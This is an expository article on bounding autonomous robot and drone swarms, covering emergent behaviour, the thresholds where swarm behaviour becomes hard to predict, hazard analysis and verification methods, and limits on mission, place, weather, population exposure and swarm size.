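# Bounding the use of autonomous swarms: containing emergent risk and what it costs in learning

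## Swarms, emergent behaviour and why their use is bounded

A swarm is a large group of robots or software agents that coordinate mainly through local interaction, without a central controller. Each member senses what is near it, or exchanges messages with a few neighbours, and acts on that information alone. The behaviour of the whole group, such as gathering in one spot or moving off together in one direction, results from many such reactions and is not written into any single program. Engineers took the idea from ant colonies, fish schools and flocks of birds. They now work on swarms for search and rescue, mapping, farming and military reconnaissance.

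Nobody specifies the group's behaviour directly, so nobody can fully check it in advance. One way to keep a swarm safe is to restrict its application space, meaning the tasks it may perform, the places and conditions in which it may operate, and the capabilities it may use. Each restriction, such as a ban on flying over houses or a cap on speed, is a bound.

### What counts as a swarm

Researchers do not agree on a definition of emergence. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, compared definitions from the literature and listed these conditions: several agents with similar abilities, a group behaviour that an observer can recognise, agents that sense their surroundings and choose their own actions, interaction between agents, and no leader or outside control. A flock of starlings meets all of these conditions. A drone light show can also form a recognisable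 shape, but it does not meet them all because the drones follow a plan that someone made beforehand.

From outside, a swarm can look the same as a group whose members do not react to one another. Six dots moving round a circle might be robots reacting to one another, objects carried by a current, or points on a rigid wheel. The difference matters for safety because the operator of a drone light show can check the planned flight paths for collisions before take-off, whereas a swarm has no planned paths to check.

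### From local rules to group behaviour

Flocking is the standard example. In 1987 Craig Reynolds proposed three rules for imitating it, which *Optimal flock formation induced by agent heterogeneity* (2025) restates: avoid collisions with nearby flock mates (separation), match their velocity (alignment), and move towards the centre of the local group (cohesion). None of the rules specifies where the flock should go or what shape it should take. If one agent points a little to the left of its neighbours, alignment turns it back towards them and turns them slightly towards it. As this repeats across the group many times a minute, the headings converge on a direction that nobody set.

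The rules also work on real machines. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, flew ten small quadrotors outdoors near Bordeaux. Each drone reacted to only two neighbours, the ones with the most influence on it. At every update the controller changed the drone's course by a sum of three terms:

δcourse = δcourse_social(γ_Ali, γ_Att) + δcourse_nav + δcourse_intruder

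The navigation term steers each drone along its own route, and the intruder term steers it away from intruding aircraft. The social term produces flocking through two gains. The alignment gain γ_Ali sets how strongly a drone copies its neighbours' heading, and the attraction gain γ_Att sets how strongly it moves towards them. In two flights that differed only in alignment gain, the ten drones milled about in a loose cloud when the gain was low and flew together in one direction when it was high.

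### What emergence means and how far anyone can predict it

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interactions between agents and that nobody programmed into any one of them. It can be predictable. Flocking is emergent even though everyone who loads the flocking rules into drones now expects a flock. Some authors do include surprise in the definition, and Daniel Trusilo, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* in 2022, quotes a definition on which emergent behaviour "cannot easily be predicted" from the behaviour of the parts. Surprise belongs instead in the definition of emergent risk, the risk of harm from emergent behaviour that nobody intended or foresaw.

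How much surprise to expect depends on the type of emergence. In *Types and Forms of Emergence* (2005), the computer scientist Jochen Fromm proposed four types, which differ in how the whole affects its parts.

| Type | Feedback | Examples | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, nominal | None from the whole to the parts | Clocks, steam engines | Predictable |
| II, weak | From the group back to its members | Flocks, fish schools, foraging ants | Predictable in principle, though not in every detail |
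| III, multiple | Many loops at once, with learning and adaptation | Stock markets, ecosystems | Chaotic or not predictable |
| IV, strong | Between whole evolutionary systems | Life, culture | Not predictable even in principle |

A flock belongs to Type II. The birds' movements make the flock, and the flock limits where each bird can go. The rules and starting positions determine the outcome, but often the only way to find it is to run a simulation. Fromm also separates damping feedback, which keeps a group stable, from amplifying feedback, which produces crashes and fads. The scheme rests on judgement rather than measurement, and Vega and Nowzari use only three types, treating Fromm's "multiple" emergence as several kinds at work in one system. Its practical warning is that a swarm with fixed rules, which is Type II, has begun to move into Type III once its members rewrite their rules as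 they go.

Even when robots follow fixed rules, knowing that their behaviour is predictable in principle gives little assurance that anyone can predict it in practice. In 2014 Gauci and colleagues published a very simple rule for making robots gather. Each robot has a one-bit sensor that detects whether another robot is straight ahead. The rule consists of four wheel speeds, (−0.7, −1, 1, −1), two for each sensor reading. A robot that detects no other runs both wheels backwards at slightly different speeds, so it reverses round a circle with a radius of about 14 centimetres. A robot that detects another turns its wheels in opposite directions and spins on the spot. The robots have no memory and do no arithmetic. In simulations and experiments with real robots, the groups usually gathered.

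The robots do not always gather. Daymude, Harasha and colleagues (2021), in *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation*, proved that groups of four or more can jam. If the robots start in pairs, back to back, each one sees no other robot, tries to reverse, and pushes against its partner for ever. Steinberg and Solovey (2025), in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, found a hidden assumption in the original proof for two robots. When they simulated two robots from 10,000 random starting states, the rule failed in 4.24% of them. They also proved that no rule of this form, whatever its four numbers, gathers groups of every size from every starting state.

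The two groups interpret the effect of noise differently. Daymude and colleagues point out that real robots slip and jostle, which frees them when they jam, and their simulated swarms still gathered when the sensor was wrong up to 5% of the time. Steinberg and Solovey simulated a robot shut inside a ring of others, added wheel errors and slippage, and found failed runs under every setting. Getting this far took eleven years, even for robots controlled by one bit and four numbers. A proof is much less likely for a drone that has a camera and a radio link and flies in gusting wind.

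### Thresholds

A group's behaviour is hardest to predict where a small change in conditions can switch it from one kind of behaviour to another. *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles* describes such a switch in an early physics model of flocking. When noise fell or density rose, particles that had been moving at random began to move together.

Verdoucq and colleagues looked for the same kind of threshold in their drones. They measured polarisation, which is high when all the drones head the same way and low when their headings scatter, and located the threshold where polarisation fluctuated most. In simulation that happened at an alignment gain between 0.05 and 0.075, and by 0.1 the swarm had settled into aligned flight. Outdoors, the unstable region ran from 0.1 to 0.2, so an engineer who trusted the simulator and chose a gain of 0.15 to leave a margin would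 have put the real drones in the middle of it. The researchers attribute this difference between simulated and real performance, known as the reality gap, mostly to a simplified model of how the drones respond to commands. The field data are thin, with one outlier inside the unstable region, but the shift is large. When the researchers doubled the simulated swarm from ten drones to twenty, the threshold gain also roughly doubled, so a setting that is safe for one swarm may not be safe for a larger swarm of identical drones.

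Delay can have a similar effect. *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots* (2013) describes simulated drones that hover steadily at a target under ideal conditions but swing back and forth when their information about each other arrives late, which can cause collisions.

The collective behaviour of learning agents can change abruptly when they cross an unknown threshold. Bektas, Alsina and Rulands (2025), in *Emergent interactions lead to collective frustration in robotic matter*, simulated 200 agents on a ring of sites. Each had its own neural network, trained with a penalty for moving onto an occupied site. With fewer than 0.3 agents per site, they all learned to travel in the same direction, and collisions became rare. At 0.3 and above, they split into two nearly equal streams that ran head-on into each other. Their average reward rose at first, then fell as the streams formed,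 and the group stayed in this worse state for long periods even though no agent had a goal that favoured it. The figure of 0.3 does not apply to drones in open air, because agents on a ring have no room to step aside, but the abruptness of the change is more worrying than the specific threshold.

### Why engineers want emergence anyway

An engineer could avoid most of this by giving up emergence and planning every path, as a light show does, but would lose what makes a swarm worth building. Since no member is in charge, the group has no single point of failure and can keep working, though less well, after losing some robots. It can respond to a changed field or a new obstacle without new instructions. The same simple program, which is easy to debug on one machine, can run on ten machines or a thousand. Vega and Nowzari suggest that a system with no weak emergence is likely to be inflexible,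 and *A checklist for safe robot swarms* attributes both the benefits of swarms and the difficulty of making them safe to self-organisation.

In the drone flights near Bordeaux, the swarm broke formation when an intruder drone flew at it, then recovered within five or six seconds. In simulation, swarms near the threshold recovered fastest. Their sensitivity is useful against an intruder, but the researchers acknowledge that it also makes them more vulnerable to measurement errors and gusts of wind. Control is difficult for the same reason. An operator can't steer the group directly and can only change the rules and settings of its members, and the effect of those changes on the group's behaviour is hard to predict.

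Trusilo argues in the Lieber Institute post that single drones may become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable at its task. That may well be right for the mission, but it is little comfort to a bystander who encounters a single drone. A malfunction can also snowball through agents that depend on one another, as *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, warns.

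### Three kinds of bound

If the behaviour resists prediction, it helps to ask what else the harm depends on. A rough formula is enough:

expected harm = exposure × chance of bad behaviour × consequence

Exposure can stand for the number of times the swarm comes near a person during a mission, chance for the probability that such an encounter goes wrong, and consequence for the injury or damage when it does. Emergence makes the chance hard to know, but a probability cannot exceed one, so expected harm cannot exceed exposure times consequence. Limiting exposure and consequence therefore limits expected harm without requiring anyone to predict the swarm's behaviour. This limit is pessimistic because it assumes that every encounter goes wrong, when most end well, but that assumption makes it usable when little is known about the chance.

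Bounds on the mission limit exposure to the swarm by fixing the task, the number of agents, and where, when and in what weather they operate. A swarm that works only over empty fields could behave bizarrely there without hurting anyone.

Bounds on the agents' capabilities limit how fast a robot can go, how much it weighs, how far it can travel and what it can carry or operate. They mainly make harm less severe, since a light, slow robot hits less hard. Some also rule out a bad outcome altogether. For example, a drone with no release hook cannot drop a load on anyone. The Australian article mentions in passing that robots' functions and capabilities limit how far they can depart from the planned order of movements.

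Bounds on the consequences of failure apply once something has gone wrong. They include ways for a robot to reach a safe state, in which it does little harm (for example, landed or switched off), and measures that stop one failure from causing others.

Abeywickrama and Wilson (2023), in *AERoS*, apply this way of thinking to a swarm of robots that stores and fetches coats at public events. They want the swarm to be safe "regardless of emergence", so their example requirements include many physical limits. Robots must stay below 0.25 metres per second within three metres of a guest, work only on dry floors, and be light enough to keep the force of a collision within acceptable limits. An inspector can check each of these without a theory of how the robots will group themselves. The researchers tested nearly all their requirements in a simulation of a four-by-four-metre laboratory. Conditions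 there differ from those in a crowded foyer, so the example is better evidence that such bounds can be written than that they are sufficient.

The argument from the formula holds only if the limits on exposure and consequence hold whatever the swarm does. A boundary does not reduce exposure if the swarm's own rules can carry it across, so something that does not share the swarm's unpredictability must enforce it. The limit on consequence must also cover the whole group, because identical robots running identical rules can fail together. A bound may also make bad behaviour more likely. Confining the same number of robots to a smaller area reduces the number of people they meet but raises their density, and in several of the models above, higher density tips a group over a threshold.

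Another kind of objection is that bounds reduce experience as well as harm. A swarm can adapt inside tight bounds, changing its behaviour in response to its surroundings while its rules stay the same. Learning is a lasting change in the rules or parameters, or in what the makers know about the swarm, and it requires experience. Verdoucq and colleagues discovered that their simulator had put the threshold in the wrong place by flying real drones through the unstable region. A bound that kept the alignment gain well away from any suspected threshold would have prevented some rough flying but left the error in the simulator. However, they could run the experiment only because of other bounds. They used 500-gram drones in a virtual arena 50 metres across, with a geofence (a software boundary that stops a drone from leaving the permitted volume).

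### An invented search mission

In an invented example, thirty drones search farmland for a missing person. Each weighs 2 kilograms, has a top speed of 15 metres per second and can fly for 20 minutes on its battery. They coordinate without a central controller by following local rules: each drone keeps clear of its neighbours, stays within reach of them and moves towards unsearched ground.

Exposure here means the missing person, who may be lying injured in a ditch, the volunteers walking the hedgerows, and anyone who lives or works on the farms. The consequence of one drone coming down is a 2-kilogram impact at up to 15 metres per second, and it grows if several come down in the same place. Nobody knows how likely thirty drones are to converge on one spot or drift together towards a road. Flight time partly bounds the mission even before anyone writes a rule for it. At top speed for the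 full 20 minutes, ignoring wind, a drone covers 18 kilometres and must then land.

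## Finding out what harm the swarm could do

Before anyone chooses bounds for the thirty search drones, someone has to list the hazards, which are potential sources of harm such as two drones colliding above a footpath. The usual process is to describe the task, the place and the people who will be there, list the hazards, judge how likely and how serious each one is, and write a measurable requirement for each. Bounds come after that, because a speed limit set without the list may guard against the wrong danger.

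Most methods for identifying the harm a swarm could do come from ordinary engineering and tend to focon parts that break. A swarm can also do harm while every robot in it works as designed, so the list of possible harms has to cover the group as well as the individual robots.

### Ten questions to ask first

Edmund Hunt and Sabine Hauert of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory published *A checklist for safe robot swarms* in 2020. It lists ten questions for engineers to answer before a swarm leaves the laboratory. The first four concern the project as a whole: whether the use is ethical, whether it complies with the law, whether there is a way to analyse failures, and whether users can step in to prevent unwanted behaviour. The other six cover physical harm, behavioural harm (people suffer because the robots do their job wrongly) and security, with one question on each for a single robot and one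 for the whole swarm.

In the worked example, one hundred small floating robots called bubblebots spread out over an enclosed harbour, measure pollutants and display the readings with coloured lights.

| Kind of harm | One bubblebot | The whole swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A seabird or fish could swallow it, or it could sink and become litter | The robots could pile up in one place and damage boats, or disturb the way animals feed |
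| Behavioural | A disturbed sensor could make its light flicker and worry people on the quay | The group could misjudge the water, so that pollution goes unnoticed or a false alarm disrupts the harbour |
| Security | An attacker could hijack its radio or reprogram it | An attacker could slip in robots with false readings, or put fake pollutants in the water |

An engineer testing one bubblebot could confirm that it is too small to damage a boat, but would have no reason to consider what a hundred could do to the same hull. Studying how the group moves would not reveal that a fish can swallow one of the robots.

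Several of the proposed remedies are bounds. The robots float, run on low power, switch off when they fail, and are too large for a bird to eat. Their mission would at first be limited to finding pollutants that are not critical to safety and that a person can easily check. The remedy for crowding is weaker. Hunt and Hauert propose "algorithmic safeguards" against dense groups, but if those safeguards are part of the rules by which the robots move, their effect is subject to the same uncertainty they are meant to remove.

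The answers also need checking against one another, because two answers together can imply a restriction that neither contains alone. In answer to the fourth question, an operator on the quay can broadcast a stop message, and the robots then gather in one area of the harbour for collection. But a hundred robots in one area is the physical hazard identified under the sixth question, so the collection point has to be somewhere without boats.

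### Judging the risks under BS 8611

Designers need to assess the risk of each hazard to know which ones matter most. The British standard BS 8611 guides them through an ethical risk assessment of a robot, and *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) applies its 2023 edition to swarms. The standard defines an ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's mental well-being, society or the environment, and an ethical risk as the probability of that harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to its source. It describes 20 hazards and risks under four headings (societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental) and suggests ways to reduce each one. These hazards extend the assessment well beyond injuries, to matters such as surveillance and lost jobs.

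Winfield and colleagues would start looking for risks before there is a design. The developers present the idea to a group that might include residents, local officials, lawyers and regulators, and this group can reject it. If the group accepts the idea, the developers write the requirements, and a team drawn from the developers and the group goes through them asking what could go wrong, for single robots and for the swarm. The team assigns each risk a level and a mitigation, a measure to make the harm less likely or less serious. After simulations, robot trials and verification, reviewers check whether the design includes the mitigations and whether it has introduced new risks, for example through the robots' materials. They can send the design back. Once the swarm is in service, a governance board takes over monitoring it.

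One of their four invented cases is a neighbourhood-owned swarm of courier robots that carry parcels, pastries and shared goods from door to door. The robots could trip people, block a hospital entrance, film residents or carry drugs. The proposed mitigations include small, light robots that stop before a collision, a cap on how many deliveries can arrive at once, and no delivery without the receiver's consent. These are bounds on capability and on the mission, and an inspector can check them. To prevent blocked entrances, they propose designing the control so that robots do not bunch together, which again relies on the swarm's own behaviour. Removing hospital entrances from an independently enforced map of permitted places would replace that reliance with a bound.

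In another case, thirty large drones patrol California day and night for three months to find and put out forest fires. Each can travel 1,000 kilometres and carries a heavy load of extinguishing agent. The assessment rates as high the risk that the swarm puts out a fire somebody lit on purpose, such as a controlled burn or a barbecue. The mitigation is to let the drones search by themselves but require human approval before they attack any fire. Winfield and colleagues also suggest flying only in high-risk areas at high-risk times to save fuel. This reduces the time that heavy aircraft spend above people too. Other mitigations, such as clear markings and thorough testing, may be worthwhile and do not restrict what the swarm can do.

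The risk levels record estimated likelihood and leave out severity, so a designer cannot tell from them how tight a bound should be. Collisions get a "medium" in both cases, although a courier robot might bruise a shin and a loaded firefighting drone could kill someone. The likelihood estimates also rest on little evidence. Winfield and colleagues know of no commercial swarm in real-world use, so there are no accident records to count, and they acknowledge that the process is subjective and may not expose every risk.

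### From a robot's fault to a measurable requirement

"Avoid blocking the exit" is a reasonable aim, but nobody can test it until someone says how many robots, how close and for how long. AERoS, the process that Abeywickrama and Wilson tried out on their coat-carrying swarm, is largely a way of getting from the aim to the number. It has six stages:

1. Describe the swarm, its surroundings and the behaviour it should produce, and identify the hazards.
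2. Turn the hazards into safety requirements, then check these by expert review and in simulation.
3. Decide what data, test environments and measurements the later stages need, including tests with faulty robots.
4. Choose rules for the single robots that should produce the wanted group behaviour, and try them out.
5. Verify the result against the requirements.
6. Put the rules on the real robots, test them in realistic conditions, and log where reality departs from the tests.

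Each stage also adds to a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim of safety to its evidence. Developers return to earlier stages when a later one reveals a problem.

In the first stage the developers trace how a fault in one robot spreads to its neighbourhood and then becomes a hazard for the whole swarm. Suppose half of a robot's wheel motors fail and it stops in an aisle. Its neighbours steer round it, get in one another's way and slow down, and soon a group of healthy robots is blocking the route to the door. Abeywickrama and Wilson warn that real sequences can be hard to separate into distinct causes, so they write their requirements for the resulting swarm-level hazard. For example, a limit on the share of robots standing still applies whether the cause was a motor fault, a radio fault or a crowd of guests.

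| What to measure | Example requirement for the cloakroom |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Fewer than one a day at over 0.5 m/s without faults, and fewer than two with faults |
| Speed | Below 0.5 m/s within 2 metres of a trained worker, with a stricter limit near guests |
| Swarm size | A trained person monitors between 5 and 20 robots at a time |
| Closeness to people | Robots come within 2 metres of a person fewer than 10 times in 1,000 seconds, or 20 with faults |
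| Density of objects | The swarm works properly with up to four boxes and robots per square metre |
| Standing still | Fewer than 10% of the robots are stationary outside the delivery area at any time |

Other requirements assume that some of the robots are already faulty. For example, when half of them have motor faults, the number standing still must rise by less than 10%. This assumption is useful because a large swarm will usually have at least one faulty robot.

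A requirement with precise numbers can still be impractical to test. One allows an increase of less than 0.1% in hard collisions when a tenth of the robots lose communication. The baseline is fewer than one hard collision a day, so no trial of realistic length could detect a change that small. Another requirement restricts the swarm to places where people carry devices that reveal their location to the robots. It is the only requirement that Abeywickrama and Wilson left out of their simulation checks, but it is important because a robot can slow down near a guest only if it has the guest's location. Their process also leaves out robots that learn, so a swarm whose members rewrite their own rules would need more than these six stages.

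### What the standard methods of risk analysis miss

AERoS assumes that somebody has already identified the hazards. Engineers have many general methods for this, and in *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems* (2021), Kaloudi and Li examined whether four of them could find emergent risks. Their example is a drone swarm in which an attacker feeds false data to the sensors. The drones misjudge their position or speed, their controllers issue wrong commands, and the errors spread through the group. Kaloudi and Li judged each method on seven factors that help such risks grow, including scientific unknowns, tight coupling between parts, feedback that amplifies a disturbance, change over time, and information that some parts have and others lack.

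With STPA-SafeSec, an analyst starts from the losses to be avoided and works back to the control actions that could cause them. It was the only one of the four methods to deal well with interactions between components, feedback and change over time. It does not handle uncertainty, and because it works from the top down, it can lack detail about single components. With FMVEA, the analyst examines how each component could fail or be attacked, but overlooks harm that arises from interactions between them. A Bayesian belief network links causes to effects by probabilities, so it handles uncertainty, but it is static and must be rebuilt when the system changes. The fourth method, a unified framework by the risk researcher Terje Aven, also handles uncertainty and lets the analyst work both from causes to effects and from effects to causes, but its event trees and attack trees are static too.

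No method covered all seven factors, and Kaloudi and Li recommend using them together. For the search drones, an analyst might use STPA-SafeSec to identify which combinations of commands could bring several drones over the same volunteer, and then a Bayesian network to estimate how likely those combinations are. Kaloudi and Li based their comparison on the literature. Giving each of the four methods to a different team and counting the hazards each team found would provide better evidence. They also considered only the two simpler types in Fromm's scheme, and the methods would probably perform worse on learning swarms.

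Vega and Nowzari argue that what counts as a swarm or as emergence depends on the observer's perception and tacit knowledge. If they are right, the contents of a hazard list also depend on the observer, whichever method is used. A firefighter, a farmer and a control engineer watching the same simulated drones will notice different patterns, and a pattern that nobody recognises as dangerous is left off the list. This is a good reason to use a mixed assessment team, as Winfield and colleagues do, though a mixed team can still miss hazards.

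### Can anyone validate a swarm?

Once the requirements are set, engineers can verify a swarm (check that it meets them) and validate it (check that it is fit for its purpose in the real world). Winfield, Harper and Nembrini (2005), in *Towards dependable swarms and a new discipline of swarm engineering*, compared engineering methods for conventional safety-critical systems with the research on swarms. They saw no reason why validating a swarm should be harder than validating any other complex system, but concluded that many of the necessary tools did not exist.

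The objection is that no process can yet guarantee that a swarm's behaviour will be harmless in all circumstances. Early work made more progress in predicting whether a swarm would do its task than in showing that it would do no harm along the way. For example, a swarm may find every survivor of an earthquake but injure some of them in the process.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. Nobody has shown that an airliner is benign in all possible circumstances either. Regulators approve airliners based on evidence about particular hazards within stated operating limits, and by that standard the 2005 claim is reasonable. It is still unclear whether engineers can produce such evidence for swarms.

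Testing reveals some of the harm a swarm could do, but the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) points out that field tests and simulations cover only particular instances of a swarm's behaviour. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover all the cases in a model. In model checking, its most common form, software explores every state the model can reach and reports any path to a forbidden one.

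A large swarm can have too many possible states for a computer to check them all. Each coat-carrying robot has six states (searching, picking up, dropping off, and avoiding a collision during each of these), so five robots have 6⁵ = 7,776 possible combinations and thirty have about 2 × 10²³. One remedy is to count how many robots are in each state and ignore which robot is which. That reduces the thirty-robot case to 324,632 combinations, which a computer can manage, but a simple count no longer records where any robot is.

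Other researchers prove properties for swarms of any size. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) presents a technique for showing that no number of agents can bring about a forbidden state, such as two agents in a restricted area at once. This is useful because a swarm's size may change during a mission. But a proof holds only for the model, and *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) notes that earlier techniques for checking emergent properties left out the robots' physical dynamics, which may decide whether unforeseen behaviour appears. *Towards a Formal Specification for Self-organized Shape Formation in Swarm Robotics* (2025) is at an earlier stage. It describes shape formation in Z, a mathematical notation for stating precisely what a system should do, and a later proof could then try to show that a swarm meets this specification.

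#### The cloakroom, checked four ways

The fullest comparison of methods on one swarm again uses the cloakroom. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether five robots would keep clear of a fire exit while fetching three carriers in an arena 3.7 metres square. No robot was allowed in a red zone by the exit, and only one at a time was allowed in an amber zone around it. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one and five with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also built formal models from the simulation data and checked them with a model checker.

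All four methods showed that the swarm broke the rule. In the model built from the simple simulator, the checker produced a path on which a robot was in the red zone at step 11 of 200. The amount of trespassing differed between the detailed simulator and the real robots:

| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
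| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

Part of the difference may be chance, because ten trials were compared with five and the robots wander at random. Still, the difference is in the unwelcome direction on every row, and it is fourfold for two or more robots in the amber zone. The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the formal models used probabilities from the simulators and so were not an independent check on them.

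The fault was easy to find, because the robots searched by random walk and the tape marking the zones on the floor had no effect on them. Still, the exercise shows that these methods can catch a violation that the team has thought to look for. As a repair, Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest bounding where the robots can go, by placing a Bluetooth beacon at the fire exit and redesigning the robots to avoid it.

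#### Eight drones outdoors

More recent work checks safety during flight. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, put a collision check on eight quadrotors and flew them outdoors. Every half second, each drone calculates a box containing the positions it could reach in the next four seconds, given its current motion and the error in its satellite positioning. It broadcasts the box to the others. If a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it brakes and hovers. Because the check depends only on whether two boxes overlap, nobody has to predict the pattern the swarm will form.

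To test it, the researchers interrupted an ordinary tracking mission and ordered all the drones to the same point at the same height. The check detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened. It did so although about 40% of the messages never arrived. If losses are independent, the chance that at least one of five messages gets through is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99

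and at two messages a second there is time for five within the four-second window, even after a typical delay of about half a second. Independence is the weak point in this calculation. A hill or a jammer can block every message for several seconds, and in the second phase of the experiments the slowest message took 2.8 seconds to arrive.

This is strong evidence by the standards of the field. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 recent papers on controlling or verifying swarms and found that 8% reported any outdoor experiment and only 1% reported flying more than three drones. But the evidence covers only one property. Even if all 140 attempts were independent, an unbroken run would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 2%, and attempts in which several drones converge on one point are not independent.

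#### What is left for bounds

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists open problems for several other kinds of autonomous machine. For a robot arm that grasps space debris, it is hard to carry results over from simulation to hardware. For nuclear inspection robots, it is hard to show that the assurance is acceptable. This supports the 2005 comparison, since swarms share these problems and add their own, above all the number of possible interactions. Twenty-one years after that comparison, engineers can verify particular properties of particular swarms under stated conditions, but they have no method for verifying the absence of hazards nobody has listed.

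The stated conditions need enforcing as well. Phillips and colleagues chose the four-second window because, in simulation, it gave drones flying at up to 10 metres per second enough time to stop. The invented search drones fly at up to 15, and with the same brakes they would need more than twice the distance. There are also thirty of them instead of eight, so at two messages per drone per second, the radio network would carry 60 messages a second instead of 16. Phillips and colleagues calculate that the onboard computers could handle checks for nearly 4,000 drones, but they expect the radios to fail long before that. Relying on the published result for the search therefore requires either capping the speed and number of drones near the tested values or repeating the experiment at the new ones.

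Even then, the check protects drones only from one another. It compares the boxes that drones broadcast, so it can't protect the volunteers in the hedgerows or the person in the ditch, who don't broadcast any.

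## Limiting the mission

A mission bound keeps a swarm within the conditions where there is evidence that it is safe, such as the swarm sizes and speeds at which Phillips and colleagues tested their collision check. It can specify the task, place, duration, weather, terrain, and number of agents, as well as who may be present.

Makers of automated vehicles already write limits of this kind. SAE International, the engineering body behind the standard J3016, uses the term operational design domain for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. These conditions include geography, weather, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road and traffic. A robotaxi's domain might be daylight driving on dry city streets with a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour.

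A swarm's domain also needs to include the size and density of the group, because each robot reacts largely to other robots. Both can change within minutes as robots fail, land or bunch together.

### Task

Restricting a swarm's task prevents any group behaviour that requires a forbidden action, as long as something other than the swarm's own rules blocks that action. The forest-fire drones that Winfield and colleagues imagined need human approval before they attack a fire, so no chain of interactions between them can lead them to drench a barbecue. Permitted actions can still combine into unwanted behaviour. For example, thirty search drones could all gather over the first warm object one of them detects, leaving half the farm unsearched, because their task includes flying towards a possible person.

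A task limit also depends on what the machine can recognise. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. A rule permitting attacks only on vehicles would not have prevented that strike. A search drone that mistakes a scarecrow for a casualty does less damage, but if a sighting draws in neighbouring drones, one drone's error can move the whole swarm.

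### Place and duration

A boundary protects everyone outside it, provided it holds. It has no effect on jams and collisions inside, and it can cause crowding along the edge, where drones seeking unsearched ground must turn back.

Aviation regulators define such boundaries in detail. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a method for judging drone flights, published by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, and its current version is *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024). An applicant defines an operational volume made up of the flight geography, where the drone is meant to fly, and a surrounding contingency volume, which leaves room to recover when something goes wrong. The UK CAA's *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area* asks for a range of heights and coordinates, given either as a centre point with a radius or as a polygon. *SORA risk assessment*, from the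 Finnish regulator Traficom, treats time as a fourth dimension and says applicants must also allow for navigation errors, map errors and delays.

A swarm needs a larger allowance for error than a single drone, because drones steering away from one another to avoid collisions can push the outermost ones further off course than any navigation error would. The buffer beyond the volume is a matter for enforcement.

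A time limit works best against behaviour that builds up slowly. The learning agents of Bektas and colleagues did better at first and formed their opposing streams only later, so a short enough run would have ended before collisions increased. A time limit also leaves less opportunity for the wind to change or for position errors to accumulate, but it cannot prevent a collision that develops in four seconds. The limit should apply to the whole mission as well as to each drone, because a swarm that launches fresh drones as others land can stay in the air for days even if no single drone flies for more than 20 minutes.

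### Weather and terrain

Limiting the weather and terrain in which a swarm may operate removes some triggers for bad behaviour, such as gusts that hit the swarm when it is close to a threshold and hills that block many radio messages at once.

These limits do not prevent failures that the swarm's rules produce in good conditions. The gathering robots of Daymude and colleagues can jam on a clean, level floor, and slipping helps to free them. Calm conditions can therefore be worse than slightly rough ones, so a team that tests only in still air or only in wind may miss a failure. The wind limit should also refer to gusts at flight height, because an hourly average measured near the ground can stay within the limit while gusts higher up exceed it.

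### Who may be present

Limiting who is present mainly reduces how many people a failure can reach. SORA expresses this limit as a ground risk class from 1 to 10. EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), the European Union's version of the method, bases the class on the drone's largest dimension, maximum speed and the density of people below. For a drone up to 1 metre across flying at up to 25 metres per second, the class is 2 where there are fewer than five people per square kilometre. It rises by one with each tenfold increase in density and reaches 7 above 50,000.

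The training page of the Norwegian regulator, CAA Norway, lists larger drones as outside the method where there are more than 50,000 people per square kilometre. A drone of 250 grams or less that flies no faster than 25 metres per second is in class 1 anywhere. Operational restrictions can lower the class by one or two, depending on how robust the restrictions are.

The number of drones is not among the inputs to the class, so thirty drones get the same class as one. A rough correction is possible. If the expected number of people hit is proportional both to density and to the number of drones, and each class represents a tenfold change in density, then thirty drones add

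log₁₀(30) ≈ 1.5 classes

to the figure for one. This is only an average. It does not show how much worse it would be for several drones to fall on the same footpath together.

EASA recommends static population maps as an EU-wide baseline for the density figure, but these maps show only where people usually are. They will not show a village fair or forty volunteers looking for a missing neighbour, so someone has to count the people on the day. The volunteers can also affect the swarm's behaviour, because every person walking along a hedgerow looks like a possible find and may attract drones.

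### Number of agents

Limiting swarm size affects emergence more directly than any other limit on the mission, because it changes the interactions within the swarm. It is also the hardest limit to set, because thresholds can depend on different quantities.

The safe setting for the simulated drones of Verdoucq and colleagues changed with the size of the group, but for the learning agents of Bektas and colleagues, density mattered instead. Two hundred agents are below the threshold of 0.3 per site on a ring of 1,000 sites and above it on a ring of 500, so a cap of 200 would guarantee nothing without a minimum amount of space. A small trial can also miss a threshold. The deadlock that Daymude and colleagues proved possible needs at least four robots, so a test with three could not have revealed it.

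A useful limit on swarm size sets a minimum and maximum number of agents and a minimum space per agent, and it holds only for the settings used in testing. It prevents behaviour that appears only outside those bounds, but does not prevent collisions between two neighbours or anything else that a group of the permitted size can do.

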